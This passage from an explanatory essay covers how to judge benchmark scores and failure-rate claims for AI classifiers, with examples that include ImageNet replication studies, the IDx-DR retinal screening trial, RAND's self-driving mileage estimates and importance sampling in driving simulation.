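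Many developers start from a published score instead of collecting their own photos. *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (Recht, Roelofs and colleagues, 2019) is the classic evidence on how far to trust such scores. The researchers assembled 10,000 new photos by repeating ImageNet's original procedure as closely as possible, using the same photo-sharing website, similar upload dates and the same labelling instructions. Accuracy was 11 to 14 percentage points lower on the new photos, with the best network falling from 83% to 72%. Random sampling could explain only about one point of the drop.

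The newest networks lost slightly less accuracy on the new photos than older ones did, and the ranking hardly changed. If researchers had spent years tuning their networks to the original test photos, as some suspected, the newest networks should have lost the most. Recht and colleagues concluded that the new photos were slightly harder, and that small details of how people select photos can change a score considerably.

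Later work attributes much of the drop to the scoring rule. ImageNet gives each photo one label, so a network that answers "desk" may lose the point if the label is "computer mouse", even when the photo shows both. Anzaku, Mousavi and colleagues (2024), in *The Impact of the Single-Label Assumption in Image Recognition Benchmarking*, tested 315 networks and found drops of 6 to 14 points under this rule. When they accepted any valid label, the drops shrank to between 0 and 11 points, and 78 of the networks lost less than one point.

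This correction may go too far. Anzaku and colleagues, using labels from two separate projects, counted more than one valid label on about 48% of the new photos but 16% of the originals. Volkov and colleagues, who relabelled the originals more thoroughly, found several valid labels on 33%. If labellers accepted labels more readily for the new photos, part of the improvement comes from easier marking. Anzaku and colleagues still found some difference in accuracy between new and original photos with the same number of labels, so at least part of the original drop is probably real.

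Scores can fall further when the new photos are of a different kind. For *SNAP* (2025), researchers photographed simple scenes of ImageNet-like objects while varying conditions such as exposure. Only two models matched their ImageNet accuracy, while others lost between 10% and 50%. They did worst on photos that were too dark.

*From Hosted Service to Field-Owned Infrastructure* (2026) describes a classifier with a task closer to the pet app's, naming wild animals in photos from automatic cameras. It had an F1 score of 0.991 on cropped pictures from its own dataset that were set aside for testing. F1 combines how many of a classifier's answers are right with how many of the animals it finds, and 1 is perfect. On whole photos from other datasets, it scored 0.902. Part of the difference is that the software had to find the animal before naming it, which it failed to do in 1.6% of images. But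 a developer who advertised the first score would lead users to expect about one mistake in a hundred photos, when they would see about one in ten.

A different source of photos can also change which network is best. In *Does progress on ImageNet transfer to real-world datasets?*, Fang, Kornblith and Schmidt (2023) tested networks on six practical image datasets, including photos from wildlife cameras and satellites. On several of them, networks with higher ImageNet scores were not consistently better.

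A more recent example is *Catalogue Photography as a Cold Start* (2026), about networks that learn to recognise milling tools from catalogue pictures. Less than half of the improvement from training carried over to real photographs, and one approach that did well on catalogue pictures did worse on real ones than an untrained baseline. Removing colour from the pictures and using the customer's order sheet helped most, and neither involved a better network. The researchers had 45 real photographs for one of the attributes they tested and 52 for the other, too few to tell which of the leading approaches was best.

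Rankings seem to transfer well to new photos collected in the same way as the old ones, as Recht and colleagues did, and less reliably otherwise. For the pet app, a couple of thousand photos from its own users are probably more informative than a much larger public benchmark.

### Wrong labels, and equal scores that hide differences

Volkov and colleagues found that about 12% of ImageNet's original labels were wrong. Some mistakes are understandable. One photo labelled as a Saharan horned viper shows a sidewinder, an American snake that looks almost identical. The researchers identified it by tracing the photo to a wildlife biologist in Utah.

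Wrong and missing labels affect some models' scores more than others. On the photos with at least one valid label, the general-purpose model GPT-5.4 scored 72.5% with the original labels and 77.6% with the new ones, where naming any listed object counts as correct. EVA-02, a specialised image network, stayed at about 91%. A buyer who relied on the original labels would have overestimated EVA-02's lead over GPT-5.4 by about five points.

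Even a few wrong labels can change the result when a classifier's accuracy is near the threshold. Suppose the pet app's network is right on 97% of photos, but 2% of the test labels are wrong. The network will usually classify a mislabelled photo correctly and be marked wrong, so its measured accuracy will be about 95%. That is too low to pass the test with 2,000 photos, although the network's true accuracy is high enough.

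Photos that many networks seem to get wrong are a good place to look for wrong labels. Guo (2026), in *Hard or Mislabeled?*, found 1,892 ImageNet photos that all 66 classifiers in one group got wrong. Of those for which the relabelling gave a clear verdict, 61% had a wrong label, compared with 11.1% of all ImageNet photos. However, a developer who rechecks only the network's apparent mistakes will inflate its score, because wrong labels that match its answers will remain. Rechecking a random sample as well gives an estimate of how many such labels there are.

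Guo also found that label errors can be common without changing the results much. ImageNet-Hard is a benchmark of photos on which an earlier model had failed. Of the photos it took from ImageNet, 32% had no correct label among the accepted answers. When Guo scored models on these photos against the relabelled classes, the best model's accuracy changed by about one point, and models in the top ten moved by at most two places.

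Two networks can also earn nearly the same score while failing on different photos. In Volkov and colleagues' results for photos with a single valid label, EfficientNetV2 and SigLIP scored 88.8% and 88.5%. On toys, drawings and other imitations, they scored 79.0% and 84.9%. On objects that a viewer can identify only by reading text in the picture, they scored 82.0% and 95.4%, probably because SigLIP was trained on pictures paired with text. If a fifth of an app's photos were of this last kind, SigLIP would lead by two or three points overall. These are still benchmark results, but they show why the developer should check what kinds of photos users have.

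### Right once, or right every time

Instead of training a network, a developer might pay for a general-purpose AI model that accepts pictures. These models often give different answers when they get the same photo again, whereas a conventional image classifier normally gives the same one. Encarnación, Behzad and colleagues (2026), in *What Current AI Benchmarks Leave Unmeasured*, repeated questions from two safety benchmarks and got inconsistent answers to up to 21% of them. Accuracy also differed between ChatGPT's website and the interface that programmers use, so the developer should test a model through the interface the app will use.

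*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) measured how consistently models answer questions that are easy for people, such as how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. Kelly and colleagues gave 18 models 544 questions, in 136 families of four close variants. The five best models were right on 96% to 98% of single tries. Kelly and colleagues then estimated how often each model would get all four variants right four times in a row, which takes 16 correct answers. The five best averaged 86%, ranging from 80.5% to 92.4%.

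If mistakes were random, a model that was right 97% of the time would get 16 answers in a row right only 61% of the time (0.97¹⁶). The models did better because many of their mistakes were on the same questions. On average across the 18 models, about half of the shortfall came from questions that a model got wrong on every recorded try, and the rest came from questions that it got right only sometimes.

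Small differences between models can grow when a benchmark measures consistency. Claude Opus 5.5 was 6.6 points behind GPT-6.2 Astra on single tries but 29.4 points behind on the stricter consistency measure.

Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one earlier model had got wrong, so the 86% doesn't estimate how models do on everyday questions. It also doesn't show that models are less reliable than people. Individual people, working without tools, got 90.8% of the original questions in each family right on a single try, but nobody measured how consistent they would have been over 16 tries.

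The findings about pictures are more worrying for the pet app. Misreading an image accounted for 73% of wrong answers, and giving models more time to reason helped little. It raised the consistency score of Google's Gemini 4 Carbon from only 67% to 70% on vision tasks, compared with 55% to 97.5% on mathematical and rule-following tasks. Asking another model for a second opinion may not help much either, because models often fail on the same question. In one family, 15 of the 18 models got the same variant wrong.

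Whether the developer should care about consistency depends on what users do with the photos. If they look at one photo at a time, single-try accuracy is the right measure. If the app prints a 16-page calendar of someone's dog, one cat photo can spoil it. A network that is right on 97% of photos will spoil more than a third of the calendars if its mistakes are independent.

### Whether a better score makes a better product

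An improvement in accuracy may make no difference that users care about. The best-known evidence is from the travel website Booking.com. *150 successful machine learning models* (Bernardi et al., 2019) compared new models with successful ones already in use, measuring how much each new model improved an offline metric and, in a randomised trial on the live site, a business result such as the share of visitors who book. Across 23 comparisons, the correlation between the two improvements was about −0.1, which is indistinguishable from zero.

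There are several plausible reasons for this. A model may get better at predicting clicks when the company wants bookings. Two good models also give most users the same answers, so switching between them changes little. The comparisons are weaker evidence about large differences, since every new model was compared with one that had already proved its value. They don't show that a pet app with 70% accuracy would do as well as one with 96%.

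Later studies disagree about how well offline metrics predict live results. *Identifying Offline Metrics that Predict Online Impact* (Wilm and Normann, 2025) reports a large experiment at the online shop OTTO, in which better scores on some offline metrics were associated with more clicks and sales. *Building a Unified Inline Code Editing Model for GitHub Copilot* (2026) compares five offline benchmarks with live experiments on 20 candidate models for a programming assistant. It finds some associations between benchmark scores and particular live outcomes, but no validated way to rank models by their offline scores.

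Live experiments have weaknesses too. Konishi (2026), in *A More Accurate Algorithm Comparison through A/B Testing using Offline Evaluation Methods*, shows that they can pick the worse of two algorithms more often than offline evaluation does. In a live experiment, each algorithm usually serves different users, so one may get an easier group by chance. Offline, both algorithms face the same data, and an easy sample flatters them equally. If A and B are the two estimates, the variance of their difference is

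Var(A − B) = Var(A) + Var(B) − 2 Cov(A, B),

and shared data make the last term larger, so the difference is more precise. The pet app's silent comparison of two networks on the same photos has the same advantage.

The developer therefore has reason to use both offline scores and live trials. Offline scores are good for rejecting bad networks without a live trial. Before using small differences in score to choose between good networks, the developer should check in a few live trials that higher-scoring networks have done better at something users want, such as helping them find a photo faster.

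### When these faults are tolerable

The pet app's developer can tolerate most of these faults because a wrong decision costs so little. If the network's accuracy is 91% in use instead of the 96% measured on the benchmark, the extra errors would cost about $5,000 over a year. If the developer notices the problem after a six-day trial with 10% of users, there would be only about 820 extra wrong labels, costing about $8 in total, so spending thousands of dollars on a perfect benchmark would be a waste.

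This depends on someone noticing the mistakes. Users can easily see a dog in the cat album, but they may never notice that a cat is missing from it. User corrections therefore undercount missing photos, and the developer needs the monthly random sample to find them. In the clinic, patients the network wrongly classifies as healthy have no reason to complain, so a trial that relied on complaints could look like a success while the network missed many cases.

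The stakes also depend on whether users can undo the classifier's mistakes. Suppose the developer adds a feature that frees up storage by deleting photos the classifier labels as having no pets. The network and its accuracy are the same, but a mistake can now destroy someone's last picture of a dog that has died. Keeping deleted photos for a month and asking users before removing them permanently would make most mistakes reversible again, and would probably help more than another percentage point of accuracy.

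A staged launch reliably catches only common failures. Six days with 10% of users covers about 16,000 photos. If the network labels a child as a dog once in a million photos, the trial has less than a 2% chance of including a case, although the full app would make that mistake about ten times a year.

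## How much testing a failure-rate claim needs

The rarer a failure is, the more trials an evaluator needs to show that it is rare. If a screening system misses about one case of disease in eight, a few hundred patients are enough to measure its miss rate. If a car kills someone once in a hundred million miles, measuring its death rate the same way takes hundreds of millions of miles of driving.

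### A trial where counting works

In 2018 the FDA authorised IDx-DR, the first AI system to make a medical diagnosis without a clinician reading the image. It detects diabetic retinopathy, a retinal disease that can blind people with diabetes. Evaluators judge such a system by its sensitivity, the share of patients with the disease that it detects, and its specificity, the share of patients without the disease that it clears.

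Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues (2018), in *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system*, enrolled 900 people with diabetes at ten US primary care practices to test the system, IDx-DR. After four hours of training, staff who had never photographed an eye took the pictures for IDx-DR to analyze. Professional photographers then took wider, stereoscopic pictures of the same eyes, and three expert readers graded these without knowing IDx-DR's output. IDx-DR's maker paid for the trial, but an outside contractor locked the software beforehand and kept the company from changing it or seeing results early.

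The study had both a usable expert grade and an IDx-DR result for 819 patients. The system detected 173 of the 198 who had more than mild disease, and cleared 556 of the other 621. After statistical adjustment, its sensitivity was 87.2% (95% confidence interval 81.8% to 91.2%) and its specificity was 90.7% (88.3% to 92.7%).

Abràmoff and colleagues compare these results with goals of 85% for sensitivity and 82.5% for specificity. Both estimates are higher than the goals, but the interval for sensitivity extends well below 85%, so the trial did not show that the true sensitivity exceeds 85%. The statistical test was designed to rule out a sensitivity below 75% or a specificity below 77.5%, and it ruled out both. The researchers had assumed the 85% and 82.5% figures when calculating how many patients to enrol.

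The hypothetical clinic with 4,000 diseased patients could accept at most 400 missed cases. It would miss about 510 with IDx-DR, or about 730 if the true sensitivity were at the bottom of the interval.

The sensitivity also depends on how advanced the patients' disease is. IDx-DR detected 37 of the 38 cases that threatened the patient's sight, but only 136 of the other 160, or 85%. Midway through the study, the researchers began recruiting people with poorly controlled blood sugar to find enough diseased patients, and these recruits made up about half of the diseased group. The researchers corrected the specificity for this but not the sensitivity, so the sensitivity might be lower at a clinic whose patients have milder disease.

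An almost identical system had earlier reached 97% sensitivity on a laboratory dataset. Abràmoff and colleagues attribute the drop in the trial partly to a tougher comparison, in which the experts had pictures covering more than twice as much of the retina as IDx-DR's. A clinic that relied on the laboratory score would have expected to miss 3 cases in 100 instead of 13.

A more recent system, AEYE-DS, needs only one picture per eye. Dvey-Aharon, Livne and colleagues, several of whom work for the system's maker, report three studies of it in *Autonomous AI-driven point-of-care screening for diabetic retinopathy* (2026). The goals were 82% for sensitivity and 87% for specificity. With a desktop camera, AEYE-DS had a sensitivity of 93% and a specificity of 91%, and the lower ends of both intervals (83% and 88%) were above the goals. In the two studies with a handheld camera, sensitivity was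 almost the same, at 92% and 93%, but the lower ends of the intervals (79% and 80%) were below the goal.

These intervals are wide because few of the patients had the disease. The desktop figures correspond to 53 detected cases out of 57. If the system had missed one more patient, the lower end of the interval would have fallen to 81%, below the goal.

### A guarantee from a calibration sample

IDx-DR outputs either "disease" or "no disease" whenever the picture is good enough. A clinic might prefer a network that outputs both labels when its prediction is uncertain, so that a specialist can examine those patients. Conformal prediction uses a set of labelled cases, called a calibration sample, to set the level of uncertainty at which the network outputs both.

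Suppose the clinic has 999 labelled patients whose pictures played no part in training, and will allow the network to be wrong about 10% of patients. The procedure is:

1. For each of the 999, take the probability that the network gave to the correct label and subtract it from 1. A high score means that the network was badly wrong.
2. Sort the scores and use the 900th smallest as the threshold.
3. For a new patient, calculate the score that each label would have if it were correct, and report every label whose score is no higher than the threshold.

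To see why this works, consider the score of the new patient's correct label alongside the 999 calibration scores. If all 1,000 patients are a random sample from the same population, the new score is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 1,000 (ignoring ties). The procedure reports the correct label exactly when the rank is 900 or lower, which has a probability of 90%. In general, with n calibration cases and an error allowance of α, the threshold is the k-th smallest score, where

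k = (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up,

and the reported labels include the correct one with probability at least 1 − α.

The guarantee holds even if the network is inaccurate. A poor network will report both labels for more patients, which is safe but sends more of them to the specialist.

However, the 90% is an average over all patients, so it has the same weakness as plain accuracy. If only 4% of patients have the disease, a network that gives everyone a 97% probability of being healthy will meet the guarantee without finding a single case.

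The clinic can fix this by calibrating separately on diseased patients, so that the 90% applies to them as a group. The same problem can recur within that group, for instance if the network handles advanced disease well and early disease badly. Evaluators can keep dividing patients into smaller groups, but each group needs its own calibration cases. No finite sample can give a useful guarantee for every individual patient without further assumptions.

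The 90% is also an average over the calibration samples the clinic might have drawn. With 999 cases, a particular threshold will usually work for between 88% and 92% of future patients. If the clinic buys a new camera, the guarantee no longer applies, because its new patients don't come from the same population as the calibration sample.

Conformal prediction also needs many cases when the error allowance is very small. For an error allowance of α, it gives a usable threshold only with at least 1/α − 1 calibration cases. A 10% allowance requires nine cases, and an allowance of one in a million requires 999,999.

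### What a spotless record shows

When failures are very rare, an evaluator will often see none. That result limits how high the failure rate could plausibly be, but it doesn't show that the rate is zero.

If each trial fails with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of n trials without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this chance is exactly 5%, since with any higher failure rate such a clean record would be even less likely. Solving

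(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

gives p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n). For large n this is very close to −ln(0.05)/n, and −ln(0.05) is 2.996, so the bound is about

3/n.

After 1,000 trials without a failure, an evaluator can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 3 in 1,000. The bound is about 4.6 in 1,000 at 99% confidence and 0.7 in 1,000 at 50%. Failures during the test raise the 95% bound to about 4.7/n after one failure and 6.3/n after two, where n is the number of trials.

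The formula also applies to hours or miles. To show by testing that a system meets aviation's target of one failure per billion hours, engineers would need about 3 billion hours without a failure, which is 342,000 years of continuous operation. With 10,000 copies running at once, it would still take 34 years.

### What 275 million miles would prove

*Driving to Safety*, a 2016 study by Kalra and Paddock at the research organisation RAND, is the best-known application of this formula to cars. In 2013, 32,719 people died on American roads, or 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. Dividing 3 by that rate gives 275 million miles. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour would take about 12.5 years to drive that far.

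| Claim, with 95% confidence | Miles needed without any such event |
|---|---|
| At most 190 reported crashes per 100 million miles | 1.6 million |
| At most 77 reported injuries per 100 million miles | 3.9 million |
| At most 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles | 275 million |

A self-driving car must cover 275 million miles without a single death to show that its death rate is no higher than the human average. If one person dies during the test, the car needs about 435 million miles in total to support the same claim. People often quote the 275 million figure as the distance needed to prove that the car is safer than a human driver, but that is a stronger claim.

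Even a very safe car could easily fail this test. A car as safe as the average human driver would cause three deaths in 275 million miles on average, and would have a 5% chance of causing none. A car twice as safe would have a 22% chance of causing none, so it would fail the test almost four times out of five. A car ten times as safe would have a 74% chance of causing none.

Showing that a car is better than human drivers takes far more driving, because the evaluator has to tell two similar rates apart. Write λ₀ for the human death rate and λ₁ for the car's. The number of miles needed is

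n = λ₁ × ((1.645 + z) / (λ₀ − λ₁))²,

where 1.645 corresponds to 95% confidence and z depends on how likely the test should be to recognise a car that really is better. For a car that causes 20% fewer deaths, Kalra and Paddock calculate about 5 billion miles for a 50% chance of recognising the improvement (z = 0) and 11 billion for an 80% chance (z = 0.842). The same fleet of 100 cars would take more than 500 years to drive 11 billion miles. If the improvement were only 5%, it would need 215 billion miles.

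Even with enough cars, nobody could ethically run the 11-billion-mile test before release. About 99 people would die during the test, compared with about 124 if humans drove the same distance.

Kalra and Paddock chose assumptions that keep these figures low. They assume the human death rate is known exactly, although it fell from 1.73 per 100 million miles in 1994 to 1.09 in 2013 and could change again during a long test. They also count all road deaths, including those of motorcyclists, who die at about 20 times the average rate. Excluding them would lower the human rate and increase the miles needed.

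Injuries and crashes are much more common than deaths, so testing for them takes fewer miles. An 80% chance of showing a 20% improvement requires 161 million miles for reported injuries and 65 million for reported crashes, distances within reach of today's robotaxi fleets. But a car with fewer crashes could still have more deadly ones, and people report human drivers' minor crashes less reliably. Kalra and Paddock conclude that developers can't establish safety by test-driving alone and need to add other methods, such as simulation.

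### The arguments of 1993

Aircraft engineers had faced a harder version of this problem two decades earlier, as software took over control of airliners. In 1993 two papers argued that testing could not show that such software was reliable enough.

Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, considered a program that must have at most a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. A program that just meets this requirement fails on average once in 10 billion hours, so testers running one copy would wait more than a million years on average to see it fail. With 10,000 copies running at once, they would wait 114 years on average.

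They then looked at ways of shortening the wait. One is to learn from the repairs developers make during testing. The time between failures tends to grow as developers fix bugs, and a reliability growth model extrapolates this trend. In one experiment, a program's chance of failing on each input fell from 98% after testers removed one bug to less than 0.1% after they removed six. If that trend continued, the program would meet the flight requirement after 23 repairs, but finding the 23rd bug alone would take about 340,000 years.

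Testing faster than real time helps only with systems that receive inputs infrequently. If a program receives one input a month in service and testers can run each input in a tenth of a second, the expected wait for a failure is 16 days. A flight-control program handles ten or more inputs every second, so testers can't speed up its tests much.

Another idea is to have separate teams write several versions of the program. If the versions failed independently, engineers could multiply their failure rates, as they do for hardware. Butler and Finelli object that independence is itself a claim about extremely rare events. Different teams may make the same mistake in a difficult part of the problem, and ruling this out would take as much testing as before.

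*Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) explains why repairs bring diminishing returns. Faults that cause frequent failures tend to show up early, so the remaining ones rarely cause failures. In one military-style command system, increasing the average time between failures 3.7-fold took almost 12 times as much total testing. In data from some large systems, about a third of the faults caused an error only once in roughly 5,000 years of running. Removing such a fault takes a very long time and barely improves the program.

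Littlewood and Strigini point out that at one failure per billion hours, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would still have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure over 30 years. Since an aircraft has many critical systems, this requirement does not seem excessively cautious.

According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, IEC 61508 highly recommends statistical testing for software at SIL 4, its strictest level, but another part of the standard states that extremely high reliability is very difficult to demonstrate this way.

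Some software may well be this reliable, and neither paper shows otherwise, but nobody could confirm it by testing the software before use. The arguments are weaker for a whole car than for an aircraft's controls. The American death rate is about one per 3 million hours of driving, which is roughly 300 times less demanding as a target than one failure per billion hours. A large fleet can eventually drive enough to show that it does better than this, though most of that driving would happen after its release. The 1993 arguments apply almost in full to components such as the braking software, for which carmakers want far lower failure rates.

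### Giving credit for other evidence

The 3/n rule leaves out everything engineers know about a car before it drives its first mile. Littlewood and Strigini accepted that adding other kinds of evidence would support stronger claims, though not strong enough for the most critical software. Evaluators still have to decide how much weight to give that evidence.

Bayesian inference is the usual way to combine evidence. An assessor states how probable each possible failure rate is before the test (the prior), then uses Bayes' theorem to update these probabilities with the results. But few people can honestly say how probable every possible death rate is. When a test produces few or no failures, the answer depends heavily on the prior, so an assessor who picks a prior for convenience may make the answer too optimistic without noticing.

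Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, use a method called conservative Bayesian inference to avoid this. The assessor states only a belief that evidence can support, and the method finds the most pessimistic prior that is consistent with it. Their main example works as follows:

1. The engineers aim for a death rate ε that is 100 times lower than the human rate p. Before road testing, they are confident to a degree θ, say 90%, that they have achieved it.
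2. Many priors fit this statement. If no deaths occur, the most pessimistic one assumes that a car that meets the goal only just meets it, and puts the remaining 10% of doubt on a car very slightly worse than a human driver. That is the unacceptable car that road testing is least likely to expose.
3. After n miles without a death, Bayes' theorem gives the probability that the car is at least as safe as a human driver. It is at least

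θe^(−εn) / (θe^(−εn) + (1 − θ)e^(−pn)).

4. Setting this to 95% and solving for n gives the miles needed:

n = ln(19(1 − θ)/θ) / (p − ε).

Zhao and colleagues report the results for prior confidence of 10% and 90%. The other rows follow from the same formula.

| Confidence before testing that the car is 100 times safer than a human driver | Miles without a death needed for 95% confidence that it is at least as safe as one |
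|---|---|
| 10% | 476 million |
| 50% | 273 million |
| 90% | 69 million |
| 95% | None |

Engineers with prior confidence of about 50% need almost the same amount of driving as RAND's 275 million miles. The more confident they are beforehand, the less driving they need. However, RAND's 95% confidence is how often the method gives a correct bound, whereas Zhao and colleagues' 95% is the probability that this particular car is safe enough.

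The evidence behind the prior can include simulations, tests or proofs about the network, and checks on simple safety systems that can stop the car if the network fails. To turn this evidence into a number, Zhao and colleagues suggest asking what share of similar systems, verified to a similar standard, turned out after long use to have no safety faults. Nuclear engineers may have records that help answer this. A new kind of self-driving car has few comparable systems, so 90% confidence that it is 100 times safer than a human driver seems very hard to justify.

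The saving is also smaller than it looks. Anyone who is 90% sure that the car is 100 times safer than a human driver must already be at least 90% sure that it is at least as safe. The 69 million miles raise that confidence from 90% to 95%, so most of it comes from the prior. With this prior, no amount of driving without a death would support a claim that the car is more than 100 times safer.

Deaths during testing greatly increase the number of miles the method requires. The engineers have said that the car probably meets its goal, but not by how much. Under the most pessimistic prior, a car that meets the goal now has the lowest death rate that Zhao and colleagues consider possible, one in 10¹⁵ miles. Such a car would almost never kill anyone, so a single death is very strong evidence that this car misses the goal. By their formula, one death would raise the requirement from 69 million miles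 to about 1.6 billion. In an example with 43 deaths, Zhao and colleagues calculate that showing a 20% improvement on human drivers would take 79 billion miles, compared with 5 billion by RAND's method.

These large figures depend partly on that lowest possible rate, which seems far too low. It would mean one death in more than 300 years of all American driving, although burst tyres alone kill people every year. If the lowest possible rate were one death in 100 billion miles, or about 30 a year across the country, the driving needed after one death would fall from 1.6 billion miles to about 700 million, still more than the 435 million from the standard calculation. The method therefore reduces the driving needed only when engineers have strong evidence beforehand and nobody dies in the test.

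### When the software or the conditions change

All these calculations assume that the failure rate stays the same throughout the test. Carmakers update their software often, and an update can change the rate.

If miles driven before a software update didn't count as evidence about the new version, testing would start over with each update. RAND's 100 cars would cover about 1.8 million miles in a month. If their developer changed the software monthly, a month without deaths would show only that the current version's death rate was below about 167 per 100 million miles, roughly 150 times the human rate.

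Littlewood and Strigini warn that a repair can introduce a new fault, and that there is no limit to how much worse this could make the program. The only way they see to gain high confidence in a repair is to run the program for a long time without a failure caused by the repair. This is a reason not to count the miles driven before an update in full, though developers would like to, especially when the update repairs a fault.

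Zhao and colleagues offer a compromise, which gives old miles partial credit according to how sure the engineers are that the new version is no worse. Suppose the old version has driven 69 million miles without a death, enough for 95% confidence with the 90% prior. The new version then needs this many more miles without a death to reach the same confidence:

| Confidence that the new version is no worse | Further miles needed |
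|---|---|
| 100% | None |
| 99% | 19 million |
| 80% | 170 million |

The last figure means that the new version needs more miles than the old one did, even though it is probably no worse. The engineers were 90% confident that the old version met the safety goal, but they have said only that the new version is 80% likely to be no worse than the old one, which is a weaker starting point. If they also have direct evidence that the new version meets the goal, they should use it.

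The same calculation applies when a car moves to another city with the same software, because the new city may have more snow, heavier traffic or different road layouts. Engineers who are 99% sure that the new city is no more dangerous for the car would need 19 million more miles there. They probably couldn't be that sure without driving there first.

Some developers cite falling disengagements, when a human driver takes over from the car, as a sign that each update improves safety. *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (Zhao, Robu and colleagues, 2019) considers this trend useful for planning tests but misleading as a measure of safety. As a car improves, its drivers may come to trust it too much and fail to take over when they should, which would also reduce disengagements.

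Developers can keep old evidence useful for longer by leaving the most critical part of the car unchanged. If a simple safety system prevents most serious crashes and developers change only the network, the car's overall death rate may stay roughly constant. Zhao and colleagues accept this only as a first approximation, because a new network makes different mistakes, and the safety system may be worse at catching them.

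Medical developers face the same problem when they change a product. IDx-DR's maker later paired an improved version of its software with a handheld camera that takes one picture per eye instead of two and shows less of the retina. *Mitigation of AI adoption bias through an improved autonomous AI system* describes the company's 2023 trial of this version at eight US practices. Dvey-Aharon and colleagues, whose own system competes with IDx-DR, report a sensitivity of 81% and a specificity of 82%, compared with 87% and 91% in the original trial. Because the software, the camera and the number of pictures all changed, these figures can't show which change made the results worse. But a clinic that relied on the original trial would have expected the handheld version to miss about 13 of every 100 diseased patients, and it missed 19.

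## Finding rare driving failures in simulation

Developers can't drive hundreds of millions of miles before they release a car, so they do much of their testing in simulators. A simulator calculates how the road, traffic and the car's sensors would behave, and feeds the results to the car's software. In closed-loop simulation, the software's decisions affect what happens next, so if the car brakes late, the pedestrian ahead is closer in the next frame. The robotaxi company Waymo (2026) reports that its cars have driven nearly 200 million miles on their own, and billions more in simulation.

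Developers use simulation to check that a car handles a catalogue of known situations, to search for situations where it fails, and to estimate how often it would fail in ordinary driving. Only the estimated failure rate can be compared with a target such as the death rate for human drivers.

### Testing a catalogue of situations

Scenario-based testing resembles a driving test. Engineers list situations that a competent driver should handle, such as another car cutting in, and create many versions of each by varying speeds and distances. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) propose such a test for outside assessors in *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I*. According to *Part II* (2026), they grade each version by how hard the car would have to brake to avoid a collision, then run it three times and count even one collision as a failure.

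Three runs can expose a car that usually crashes, but a car that crashes in 10% of runs still has a 73% chance (0.9³) of passing all three. The share of versions that a car passes doesn't measure how often it would succeed in real traffic, because engineers chose the versions and some occur far more often than others on real roads.

A long list of failures can also contain many near-duplicates. *Testing Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) describes a set of reported failures with only 4 distinct scenarios. The other 48 differed only in objects that didn't affect how the car should drive.

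A catalogue needs routine situations as well as strange ones. Liu and colleagues cite a finding that over 90% of self-driving car crashes happened without unusual road conditions or dangerous behaviour beforehand. Real crashes are a good source of dangerous situations. *Human Behavior-Informed Crash Scenario Generation with Real-World Crash Priors* (2026) describes a system that uses crash records to generate new scenes. These scenes showed differences in safety between five planners (the software that chooses a car's path) more clearly than recordings of ordinary traffic did.

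### Searching for a crash

Engineers can also have a program look for failures they haven't thought of. An adaptive search runs a simulation, measures how close the car came to crashing, and uses the result to choose the next run.

*Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles* (Warner, Eddy and colleagues, 2026) tests two such searches on the planner of a commercial self-driving truck. In the simulation, a vehicle cuts in front of the truck while the search program adds errors to the truck's estimate of where that vehicle is. Adaptive stress testing rewards the program for causing collisions and for using errors that are likely to occur. Diffusion-based failure sampling trains a generative model on the most dangerous 30% of its runs, then uses the model to generate new runs and repeats the process.

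Random errors caused no collisions in 2,000 runs. After 1,000 training runs each, adaptive stress testing caused a collision in about 95% of 300 further runs, and the diffusion method caused nine in 300. Adaptive stress testing tended to repeat one pattern, while the diffusion method found more varied collisions from more plausible errors. The truck could not have braked hard enough to avoid four of the diffusion method's nine collisions, and Warner and colleagues attribute the other five to the planner.

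Neither result measures how often the truck would crash on a road, because the programs were designed to make it crash. By the 3/n rule, the 2,000 random runs put the collision rate below about 0.15% per simulated cut-in, if real position errors are no worse than the simulated ones.

An adaptive search that finds no failures doesn't support any such bound. The 3/n rule needs a random sample of driving, but an adaptive search chooses each run based on earlier results and may keep refining one kind of near miss. Suppose a car would hit any cyclist who rides out from behind a parked van, but the search measures danger by the distance to the nearest car. It could simulate 100,000 cases of another car cutting in without simulating that cyclist. Engineers would learn only that this search, with this measure of danger, found no failures.

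### Importance sampling

To estimate a failure rate, engineers need to know how likely each simulated situation is in real traffic. Importance sampling uses these probabilities to estimate the rate from far fewer runs. The simulator produces dangerous situations much more often than they occur in real traffic, and the evaluator gives each crash a smaller weight to compensate.

Write p(x) for the natural probability of a situation x, and q(x) for the probability with which the simulator produces it. Let c(x) be 1 if the car crashes in that situation and 0 if it doesn't. After n runs, the estimated crash rate is

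(1/n) × [c(x₁)p(x₁)/q(x₁) + … + c(xₙ)p(xₙ)/q(xₙ)].

This works because a situation that the simulator produces 1,000 times too often gets a weight of 1/1,000, so the two changes cancel on average. The estimate is unbiased as long as q(x) is above zero for every situation that can occur and lead to a crash.

In an ideal case, the saving is enormous. Suppose a car crashes in one in a million simulated drives. The relative error of an ordinary estimate is about 1 divided by the square root of the number of crashes, so an error of 10% takes about 100 crashes, or 100 million drives. Now suppose the simulator makes the crash happen in 1% of drives, and every crash has the same weight:

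1. The weight is one in a million divided by one in a hundred, or 1/10,000.
2. In 10,000 drives there are about 100 crashes, with a total weight of 0.01.
3. Dividing by 10,000 drives gives one in a million, again with an error of about 10%.

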